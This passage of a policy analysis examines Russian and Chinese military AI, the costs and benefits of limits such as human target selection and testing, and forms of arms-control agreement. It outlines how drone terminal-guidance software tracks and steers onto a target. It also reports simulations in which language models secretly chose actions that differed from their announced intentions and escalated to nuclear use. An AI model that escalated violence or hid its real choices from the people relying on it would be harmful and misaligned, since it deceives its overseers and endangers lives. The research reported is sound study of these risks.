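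Russia has also lowered its ambitions for automated command. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026) describes a move from one comprehensive system to software that front-line units need. The move was probably partly a sensible choice and partly a response to failure.

Russia's official plans are a poor guide to its future progress on military AI. A draft strategy calls for the country to make 130,000 uncrewed aircraft a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, but these targets include civilian aircraft and do not specify how much AI the aircraft should have. In June 2025 Putin ordered that the state armament programme give AI a central place, but the programme is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it does.

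### What Dutch military intelligence reported

The Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, published its review of 2025 on 21 April 2026, about eleven weeks after Brekelmans spoke. As minister he presumably also saw classified assessments, but the public review is the best available indication of what the service was telling the government.

The MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026) supports Brekelmans on Russia's armed forces generally. The MIVD judges that they are larger and more effective than before the war in Ukraine, adapt well, and have improved most in uncrewed systems. It estimates that, in the best case for Russia, they could have enough combat power for a regional conflict with NATO within a year after the fighting in Ukraine ends.

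According to the same review, however, Russia lacks its own reconnaissance satellites, so it cannot fully match the pace of modern warfare. To compensate, it is buying satellites and images from Chinese companies. The MIVD does not know whether Russia can afford its military expansion in the long run.

The review covers AI only briefly. The MIVD mentions it as a way for Russian hackers to automate part of their attacks, and as one of the military "trump cards" that China prioritises, along with quantum technology and biotechnology. The review gives no numbers, names no AI weapon in service in either country and does not compare their pace with the West's. The MIVD judges that China is now probably level with the United States in offensive cyber operations, but attributes much of that to a reorganisation of China's cyber units, not to AI.

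The Dutch public record supports a claim that Russia is adapting fast, particularly with drones, but it contains only half a sentence supporting the specific claim about AI in China.

### China: what its armed forces are buying

Analysts study Chinese military AI mostly through paperwork, which is plentiful, because nobody has recovered the technology from a battlefield as Ukraine has recovered Russian drones.

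In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined thousands of requests for proposals that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. They present the requests as evidence of priorities and ambitions. For example, a request for ship-tracking software shows that someone in the PLA wants to track ships better, and it may also show that the existing software is bad.

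Contract awards are stronger evidence because they show that an army has chosen a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which 1,222 won only one. Eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutes with long ties to the military. CSET found that newer private suppliers won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutes, though they still face barriers. The PLA is evidently drawing on a wide range of companies, but a single contract may be for a small trial.

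A comparison with an earlier CSET study is too weak to show how fast China is moving. That study analysed 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, and the newer figure works out at more than 1,400 a year, which would be a fourfold increase. But the two studies drew on different sets of records, and buyers everywhere have become quicker to call a product AI since 2020.

### Language models, swarms and the Pentagon's view

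The PLA has also been trying out commercial language models. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that it uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Procurement records showed that the military had looked for servers to run such models in a command system. It had also explored using them for medical records and for writing software on isolated networks.

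The committee chairmen want the government to restrict Chinese models, so they had a reason to choose striking examples. The procurement records are still decent evidence that the PLA is experimenting widely, but they don't show whether any commander relies on a language model for a decision. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that these researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train their own. That speeds up Chinese work, but it also suggests that the researchers found the American models better for the purpose.

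The most visible evidence on uncrewed vehicles is China's military parade of September 2025, which included ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* cites purchasing records that show the PLA testing AI for some of the same purposes, including uncrewed combat vehicles and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. Together, the parade and the records make it very likely that China has a real programme, but they don't establish how advanced it is.

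The more recent *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (International Business Times, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. The pilots are training with simulated drones, although the headline suggests they are flying with real ones. A serious air force would teach pilots a tactic before the aircraft arrives, so the report is evidence that China is preparing, but it doesn't show when the aircraft will be in service.

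The latest Pentagon report on Chinese military power, published on 23 December 2025, mostly describes 2024. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it lists Chinese investment in AI for uncrewed systems, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. China continues to "accelerate" its development of military technology, including AI, according to Small Wars Journal. But the Pentagon's analysts judge that China is still developing the concepts and capabilities for "intelligentized" warfare, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings from the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

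These judgements are compatible, because China can speed up its research while its generals are still working out how to fight with the results. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025) also lists widespread removals of senior officers among its highlights. Those removals could slow the adoption of anything new, though the effect on AI is a guess.

Spending figures don't settle how fast China is moving on military AI either. In December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* presented a consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States. That total includes ships and missiles as well as AI, so it shows only that China can afford to move fast.

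### Compared with Ukraine and the United States

Ukraine has done much of what Russia has done. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that both armies fly drones with AI on board, and that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that software could take the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027. The Strategist reported that Ukrainian officials want AI to become what one of them called a "mass technology in the army".

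The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and that in one operation robots and drones, without infantry, captured a Russian position. The article adds that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous", a caution that also applies to Russian numbers.

Russia may lead in some designs. Euromaidan Press suggested that the V2U might be better than any of Ukraine's autonomous attack drones. But the two armies are mostly driving each other forward. Each jams the other's signals, so each needs drones that can finish an attack without a signal. Russia is therefore moving fast partly because of the war and could slow down when the fighting stops, although the MIVD notes that Russia is building its combat experience into its exercises.

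China lacks that pressure. According to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026), it studies the war in Ukraine more systematically than any other outside power, but it can learn only so much from a war it is not fighting. The closer military cooperation with Russia that the MIVD describes is partly a way around that limit.

The comparison with the United States is more disputed. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) puts China behind overall, though it cites a Taiwan-based analyst who suggests China may have overtaken the US in AI for drone swarms. The three CSET researchers worried that the US was moving too slowly. In an article summarised by Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure*, they contrasted Chinese subsidies for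 adapting civilian products to military use with an American purchasing system that had long moved "at a glacial pace".

China could well be behind and catching up, which would make both accounts right. But the American system has changed since the period that most of the Chinese purchasing data cover. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new commercial models dates from January 2026. A fair comparison would need data from both countries for the same year, and no such data are public yet.

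In his sentence, Brekelmans mentions only the rivals. If Ukraine is keeping up with Russia, and the United States with China, the speed he described comes from the technology as much as from the adversaries. A Dutch minister would still have to respond to it, but he could learn from allies and partners who are also moving fast, and he would have less reason to think that the rivals are fast because they have fewer scruples.

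### How such assessments go wrong

People often mistake prototypes for weapons in service. The Russian company Kronshtadt began promoting drone swarms in 2021, and an analyst who relied on its exhibition stands would have credited Russia with a working one. Its planned combat aircraft, the Grom, was to direct ten small drones that would share out tasks and replace one another in flight. Bondar found no public evidence that anyone ever used such a swarm in combat, and Ukrainian soldiers had not seen one. Russia readily sends half-finished weapons to the front, so this absence suggests that it had no working swarm. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

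Makers also exaggerate what their weapons do by themselves. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, publicised a hit on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and reports credited the Lancet's improved AI. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought that a person had steered the last part of the flight. (They have their own reasons to play down a Russian weapon, but they also had the footage.)

The people who assess a rival usually have a stake in the answer. Ukrainian intelligence wants tighter sanctions on chips, the Pentagon wants money from Congress, and a defence minister wants a bigger budget. These interests don't make their evidence false, but they do make frightening findings more likely to reach the public than dull ones.

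The best-known example of the danger is the Cold War "missile gap". The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 election campaign. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet territory, American analysts cut their estimate of the current number of launchers to between 10 and 25, though the true number was probably four.

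American analysts in 1958 had little evidence, so they estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build if it tried, and politicians treated the estimate as a forecast. Russia's target of 130,000 uncrewed aircraft a year is easy to misread in the same way, as is a Chinese request for proposals. The comparison is limited, though, because Ukraine has hundreds of recovered processors to examine, while the Americans had never examined a Soviet missile.

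Analysts can also underestimate a rival. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953, but the first Soviet test took place in August 1949. Early in the full-scale war in Ukraine, many observers concluded that the Russian army was too rigid to adapt, but a few years later it was fielding the V2U drone. A minister who discounted every alarming report because of the missile gap would eventually dismiss an accurate one.

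### Whether the summit exaggerated the urgency

Some participants thought the A Coruña summit also had this problem. *Artificial Urgency*, a Just Security commentary on the summit, argues that marketing and public displays by governments have "fabricated a fear of falling behind". Speakers kept referring to "AI solutions" without specifying the solution or the problem. The opening panel recommended faster military purchasing to keep up with AI, but slow purchasing procedures exist partly to check that a system is safe and works.

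The commentary gives the Pentagon's January strategy as an example of what it calls "AI peacocking". Another example is a press release, reported by DefenseScoop, in which the Pentagon promised its staff "a decisive information advantage" from a chatbot service with information from X, a social network that anyone with an account can read.

Part of the commentary's argument is weak. It stresses that the methods behind today's AI go back to the 1940s and that no technology develops on its own. Both points are true, but neither shows that armies are adopting AI slowly. The V2U was a new kind of threat when Ukraine began to intercept it, even though the program it runs was already five years old. The commentary also does not examine the strongest evidence for the fear of falling behind, which is what Russia has used in Ukraine.

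Battlefield evidence is a good reply to the charge that the urgency is marketing hype. Ukraine found that Russia's V2U drone no longer had a modem, and Russia launched some 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in a single month. But this evidence covers only small programs that recognise shapes and hold a course in cheap drones under jamming. It does little to justify a rush to buy language models for headquarters, where nobody has comparable evidence that they help to win battles.

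Evidence from the battlefield also supports the commentary's main concern. If Bondar's account of the seven drones is correct, Russia fielded a weapon that targeted a crowd that included civilians, then kept developing the design. An army can field AI quickly by skipping the work of making it reliable. Some of what looks like Russian progress is a greater willingness to accept results like this, and the Netherlands would not fall behind in any useful sense by declining to match that willingness.

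### How much of the claim holds

Brekelmans was right about Russian drones. Russia is known to mass-produce drones with onboard AI that completes an attack after jamming, and to change their design within months. It has probably used at least one weapon that selects its own targets. Nobody outside Russia knows how many V2Us it has built, and it is just as unclear how often they hit their intended targets. It is also unknown whether Russia could keep up this pace in peacetime, under tighter chip controls or with a shortage of money. "Very fast" would be wrong for Russian AI research, which depends heavily on other countries' models.

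For China, the claim is plausible but harder to prove. The PLA is known to be buying and testing AI, including commercial language models, on a large scale, for many purposes and from many suppliers. China is probably improving quickly and has probably caught up with the United States in a few areas, perhaps including swarms. Outsiders don't know what its units could use in a war tomorrow, and the PLA takes care to conceal it. A photograph of an uncrewed aircraft at an operational base would be better evidence than another parade, and repeated exercises in which such aircraft visibly coped with jamming would be better still.

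## Working out what limits cost and what they add

Brekelmans's dilemma arises only for limits that reduce an army's strength. In January, Erkens asked whether the Dutch were restricting themselves needlessly, and the answer varies a lot from rule to rule.

### Sorting the recommendations by cost

| Recommendation in the Pathways to Action | Main effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and certification (paragraph 15) | Costs time | Troops wait for a system that already exists |
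| Legal review of weapons (16) | Costs time | Lawyers must first learn what the weapon does |
| Risk assessments (14) | Costs time | Staff must repeat them as conditions change |
| Human judgement over the use of force (12) | May cost capability | People are slower than software and can lose contact with it |
| Keeping systems to tested uses (15) | May cost capability | Commanders have less room to improvise |
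| Training before use (13) | Adds strength | Operators learn when the system fails |
| Data protection (17) | Adds strength | An enemy who corrupts the data can misdirect the weapon |
| Audit trails and incident reports (18) | Adds strength | An army can correct the failures it knows about |

The limits add less delay than they appear to. REAIM asks for test requirements "proportionate to intended benefits and risks", so an update to a supply-planning program needs far less testing than a new weapon. Most of the states involved already have a duty to conduct legal reviews under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, whose members include the Netherlands, Russia and China.

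Training takes time too, but it makes pilots much more likely to hit their targets. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units flying small attack drones hit 30 to 50 per cent of their targets, while new pilots hit as few as 10 per cent, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Some of that gap comes from combat experience that training can't provide. Even so, an army that sends pilots out before they finish training will waste a lot of drones.

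Keeping records of failures takes little more than storage and some clerical work, yet armies neglect it. A US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent. Without that information, the military cannot find out whether AI makes its strikes better or worse. Records can also embarrass officials or end up in court, which may explain some of the neglect, but this does not reduce the army's fighting strength.

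### How a jammed drone finishes its attack

Requiring human judgement over force is the limit most likely to put a military at a disadvantage, and the hardest case is a drone that loses contact with its operator just before it strikes.

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches live video from its camera and steers by radio. The link tends to fail close to the target, where jammers on vehicles and in trenches are strongest. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends. The pilot therefore often loses control in the last few seconds before impact.

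Terminal guidance is software that takes over for this stretch. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes one such module, the TFL-1, which its developer says works over the final 400 to 500 metres. In outline, a system of this kind works as follows:

1. The pilot flies the drone by hand until the target appears on the video, then marks it.
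2. The software stores what that part of the picture looks like.
3. In each new frame, the software finds the same object again and measures how far it has moved from the aiming point.
4. The software converts that distance into steering commands on board, so it needs no radio link.
5. The drone keeps correcting its course until it hits something or loses sight of the target.

A simple tracker follows only a patch of the image and can lose its target in smoke or a sharp turn. A neural network trained on pictures of armoured vehicles can then find the vehicle again, and the TFL-1 has both this kind of mode and a manual one. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists terminal guidance and target locking among the predictable, specific tasks that need little processing power, which is why a cheap drone can perform them.

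A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 400 to 500 metres in 14 to 18 seconds. If the control link is lost, nobody can call off the attack during that time, even if a child walks into view.

### What the hit rates show

The official who gave the 2024 figures predicted that AI would raise the hit rate to around 80 per cent. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which summarises an article by the technology writer David Hambling, reports that developers were claiming that rate a year later for drones in use. But the commander of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit, who had tested the technology, reported mixed results, and Hambling still rated human pilots above the software. These accounts are compatible, since the software may do worse than a skilled pilot with a clear picture but better than one whose screen has gone blank. Jamming reportedly brought down at least half of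 FPV drones before they reached the target.

Bondar described the improvement in terms of drones per target in a report covered by Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). With such systems, one or two drones can often achieve an objective that would otherwise take eight or nine. Taken at face value, that raises the success rate per drone from about 12 per cent to between 50 and 100 per cent. The starting figure is lower than the official's, perhaps because destroying an armoured vehicle often takes several hits.

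None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison, and the developers have a commercial interest. But there would still be an incentive to use terminal guidance if its real hit rate were well below the claimed 80 per cent. Suppose a drone costs $500, the guidance module adds $100, and a pilot without it hits 40 per cent of the time. Each hit then costs $1,250 without the module and $750 with it at the claimed rate. The module lowers the cost per hit as long as its hit rate is above 48 per cent.

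Some strikes are impossible without AI guidance. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot describes a strike from 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. According to Trench Art, a volunteer named Jajcay left his drone unit disillusioned by jamming, but within months of his departure the spread of AI guidance had largely solved the problem.

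### Which forms of human control survive

A rule that a person must be able to stop every attack until the moment of impact would forbid terminal guidance after the link is lost, so an army would lose most of these extra hits. The only way to keep that much control under heavy jamming is to avoid radio. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which gives the enemy no signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that they now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A cable adds weight, can snag and limits range, but its popularity shows that drones can be militarily useful at short range under full human control.

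A rule that a person must choose each target is much less of a military disadvantage. The pilot chooses the target before the software takes over, and loses only the chance to change it in the last 14 to 18 seconds. Most Ukrainian practice seems to fit this rule. In June, Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) described pilots who still flew by hand while neural networks steered the last part of the attack. In September, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

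The rule becomes a serious handicap when the link fails before the pilot has seen a target. This happens if jamming covers a wide area or if the drone, like the later V2Us, has no modem. The army must then either give up the attack or let software choose the target.

The army may give up less by refusing than enthusiasts assume, though the loss is hard to measure. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. The same article gives Pentagon data for Maven, the main American targeting software. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. The Maven figures were public by 2024, and the software has probably improved since. They also cover a different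 task from steering a small drone.

Choosing the area in advance is a weaker form of human control, but it could determine whether using a drone is lawful or reckless. Suppose the drone's software recognises 60 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. Near the front, where 90 of 100 vehicles are military, it picks out 54 military vehicles and an average of 0.5 civilian ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its targets are wrong. On a road behind the front, where 10 of 100 vehicles are military, it picks out 6 military vehicles and an average of 4.5 civilian ones, so 43 per cent of its targets are wrong.

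A fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, according to a New York Times report cited by Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. This was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement.

Brekelmans's dilemma therefore applies to fewer attacks than "jammed drones" suggests. A Dutch rule that a person must pick each target would be little disadvantage in most FPV attacks. It would be a real disadvantage in attacks beyond the reach of any link, but an army could reduce it by allowing exceptions only in areas that civilians have left.

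### Patriot crews and over-trust

Weak limits can also reduce military strength. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

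According to the British defence ministry's inquiry, the crew who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The aircraft's identification signal had also probably failed. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust its software. Such a system makes sense under a heavy missile attack, and the batteries did well against the missiles that Iraq fired. But the board estimated that friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles in Iraq by about 4,000 to 1, so even a very low rate of false alarms was dangerous.

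Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to defer to a machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65 per cent of the students using it followed the instruction, although accurate instruments in front of them showed that it was wrong.

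Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a more military version in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, decided whether a simulated drone should fire, and then heard an AI's opinion. The advice was random, but participants changed their minds in most cases where the AI disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

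Neither experiment used soldiers, whose training might protect them or, as with the Patriot crews, make things worse. In a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, and that the effect levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests a short introductory course could do harm. The training that REAIM recommends covers a system's limitations as well as its capabilities, and operators probably also need to practise catching the system's mistakes.

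Human approval is worth the delay only if the person can say no for a good reason. An operator who has only a minute to decide, has no independent information and habitually agrees slows the weapon down but prevents very few errors.

### What AI did at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children; other counts run as high as 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

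American forces used AI to choose targets in the campaign as a whole. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Anthropic's Claude model, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

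The evidence about the school is weaker. In October, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended it, among other sites, for attack. They also said some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. EconoTimes summarised these claims and noted that Bloomberg had not reported that the software ordered or carried out the attack. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

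The original mistake was in the data. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building had changed and flagged it in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. In March, before Bloomberg's report, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people working with outdated information were responsible. The two accounts are compatible, because software can repeat an old error and make it look recently checked.

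In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released the results of its investigation. By 23 October the Pentagon had still not said when it would release them. Reports that AI helped recommend the school as a target are therefore not officially confirmed, and nobody has shown that the school would have been safe without AI. American forces have made terrible mistakes without such software. In Afghanistan, according to Lawfare, a 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike killed 10 civilians.

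The limits that might have saved the school would have reduced military strength very little. A school does not move, so analysts did not have to check it within seconds, as they would with a jammed drone. If an analyst needed an hour to compare old and new satellite images of each target, 125 analysts could have checked all 1,000 in one eight-hour day before the campaign began. Maven had cut the time needed for target lists from hours to minutes, and analysts could have used some of the time saved for checking.

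AI can also do some of that checking, so a limit of this kind increases the use of AI. US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts have suggested automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps, so that a school could be flagged for a person to look at.

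### Language models in simulated crises

Commanders may also ask language models for advice in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation created an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

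The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) reports that opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model ever made even a minimal concession, though eight of the options allowed for one. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale, whereas Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

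Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one. An army that had tested it only in open-ended exercises would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and would have got a shock in a real crisis. (Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.)

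These results do not show that AI advice would start a war, because the models played leaders with complete authority, not advisers whom a human could ignore. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) also simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers and found much less escalation. Their models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

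League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and do not know whether this or the lack of set goals made the first two games calmer. But military staff would normally give an AI adviser an objective and a deadline, and these models became more dangerous under those two conditions. Newer models may behave differently, but Hegseth's order to field them within 30 days leaves little time to test this.

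### A worked example of speed against testing

An invented example shows when testing is worth the delay. An army has a new self-guiding drone and can fly 100 missions a month with it in a war that lasts two years. If it fields the drone now, it flies 2,400 missions, of which 60 per cent succeed and 6 per cent hit the wrong target. If it spends the first six months testing and fixing it, it flies 1,800 missions, but 80 per cent succeed and 2 per cent hit the wrong target.

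Both choices give 1,440 successes over two years, but testing cuts wrong hits by 108, from 144 to 36.

The length of the war matters a great deal.

| Length of war | Field now: successes / wrong hits | Test first: successes / wrong hits | Successes lost per wrong hit avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 360 / 36 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| 12 months | 720 / 72 | 480 / 12 | 4 |
| 18 months | 1,080 / 108 | 960 / 24 | 1.4 |
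| 24 months | 1,440 / 144 | 1,440 / 36 | none |
| 36 months | 2,160 / 216 | 2,400 / 60 | none (240 gained) |

In a one-year war, testing costs the army four successful missions for each wrong hit it prevents. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the army would otherwise hit by mistake. A drone that destroys a friendly vehicle undoes at least one success. If every wrong hit cancels one success, testing produces a net gain in any war longer than 19.5 months, instead of 24, and if every wrong hit cancels four, the threshold falls to 12 months.

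The case for a long test is weaker when software ages quickly. If the enemy changes its camouflage and jamming before the tested drone enters service, the success rate might be only 65 per cent. The army would then get 1,170 successes in two years, 270 fewer than if it had fielded the drone at once and kept updating it. Tuinman's three-week cycle would weaken the case further, since eight newer versions would come out during a six-month test.

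The army could respond with shorter tests. If it delayed the first version by one week, then checked each update while the previous version was still flying, it would lose about 23 missions in two years. Even if these quick checks achieved only half the improvement of the long test, 70 per cent of missions would succeed and 4 per cent would hit the wrong target. The army would have about 1,664 successes and 95 wrong hits, which is more successes and fewer wrong hits than if it fielded the drone with no tests. It could reserve the long tests and the full legal review for changes to what the drone may attack.

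### The case for speed, and a reply

The best argument for speed is that delay also kills people. Soldiers under attack without a working drone suffer losses while engineers are still improving one, and those losses never appear in a test report. A test range also cannot reproduce an enemy who changes his jamming every few weeks, so the front may be the only realistic test.

In a war already under way, the army can use the drone and test it at the same time. In the example, it would fly the untested version for six months and then switch to the improved one. Over two years, that gives 1,800 successes and 72 wrong hits, with 360 more successes than testing first and half as many wrong hits as never testing. For an army in Ukraine's position, that is probably the right choice, at least near the front, where few civilians remain.

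But this argument supports testing during use, not skipping tests. The army gets the extra successes only if somebody finds and fixes the faults. Faults are hard to find when a drone is jammed, because it loses its link and can't send back video of what it hit. Its makers are therefore least likely to learn about the failures that matter most, unless a second drone films the strike or somebody recovers a recorder from the first.

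The argument is also much weaker for a country at peace. If it finishes the six months of testing before a war begins, it forgoes no missions. The Netherlands is at peace, though the MIVD's warning about Russia means it should not count on many more years of it. It could also shorten the tests by using data from a war that others are fighting. In August 2026 the United Kingdom became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its systems on battlefield data. Cole and Wilkinson, who describe this arrangement, still want the British government to make testing mandatory, because they fear that rapid investment without testing could undermine the security it is meant to provide.

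## Choosing a form of agreement when rivals may not comply

An army can train its operators and test its software whatever its rivals do. It has more reason to hesitate over a limit that makes it less effective in battle, such as a rule that a person must choose each target. A government that wants such a rule but expects Russia to break it can choose between several forms of agreement. None forces Russia to comply, but they differ in what the government loses if Russia cheats and in how soon anyone would notice.

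### Five forms and how they fail

| Form | What a state undertakes | If a rival cheats | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits kept alone | To follow its own rules whatever others do | The state bears the whole disadvantage | A later government drops or waives the rules |
| Non-binding principles | To support common standards | Others can protest, but no procedure follows | States sign and change nothing |
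| Conditional promises | To hold back as long as named rivals do | The promise lapses once the state finds out | The state reacts too late, or to a false alarm |
| Confidence-building measures | To share information and keep channels open | The state has revealed more than it learned | Nobody answers the hotline |
| A treaty | To accept a legal duty, perhaps with inspections | Members can invoke the treaty, or leave it | Secret programmes, disputed findings, withdrawals |

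A state can most easily keep a unilateral limit when it doesn't much want the weapon. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, partly because they seemed to add little for a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union later expanded its own programme in secret, but the United States still did not resume production. But one minister can undo a limit that another set. Hegseth's order to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum needed no other country's consent.

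Conditional promises seem to fit Brekelmans's problem best, because they release a state from its limit when its rival does not hold back. In the London Naval Treaty of 1936, Britain, France and the United States limited the guns on new battleships to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan did not accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the Americans, who had designed their next battleships to allow the switch, fitted 16-inch guns. The British had already ordered 14-inch guns and kept them, because new ones would have delayed ships they expected to need soon.

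Software makes switching much easier. A state could develop a function that lets a drone choose its own targets, leave it disabled, and enable it if the enemy enabled one. It would then lose less by holding back alone. In the assurance game described earlier, a state whose payoff for holding back alone is −9 must be 83 per cent sure of its rival's restraint. If a function held in reserve raises that payoff to −2, 60 per cent is enough. But the rival knows the state could abandon its promise overnight, so it has more reason to prepare the same function.

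Russia has probably already used a drone that selects its own targets, the V2U, so a Dutch promise to avoid such weapons as long as Russia does would lapse immediately. A conditional promise is more useful for weapons that nobody has yet fielded, such as large swarms that hunt people, or for the period after a ceasefire.

Confidence-building measures require less, and they have a decent record between rivals. The American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 on rules and signals to prevent collisions and mock attacks at sea, and they kept holding yearly reviews through the tensions of the 1980s. They did not have to trust each other's intentions, since neither wanted a collision to start a war. Hotlines are less dependable. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Any channel for AI incidents could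 fail in the same way if a government chose not to answer.

### What it takes to confront a violator

Brekelmans argues that rules are worth having even though Russia will break them, because other states can then confront it and perhaps impose sanctions. He tried this himself as defence minister in July 2025, when he used Dutch and German intelligence to accuse Russia of stepping up its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine and called for more sanctions.

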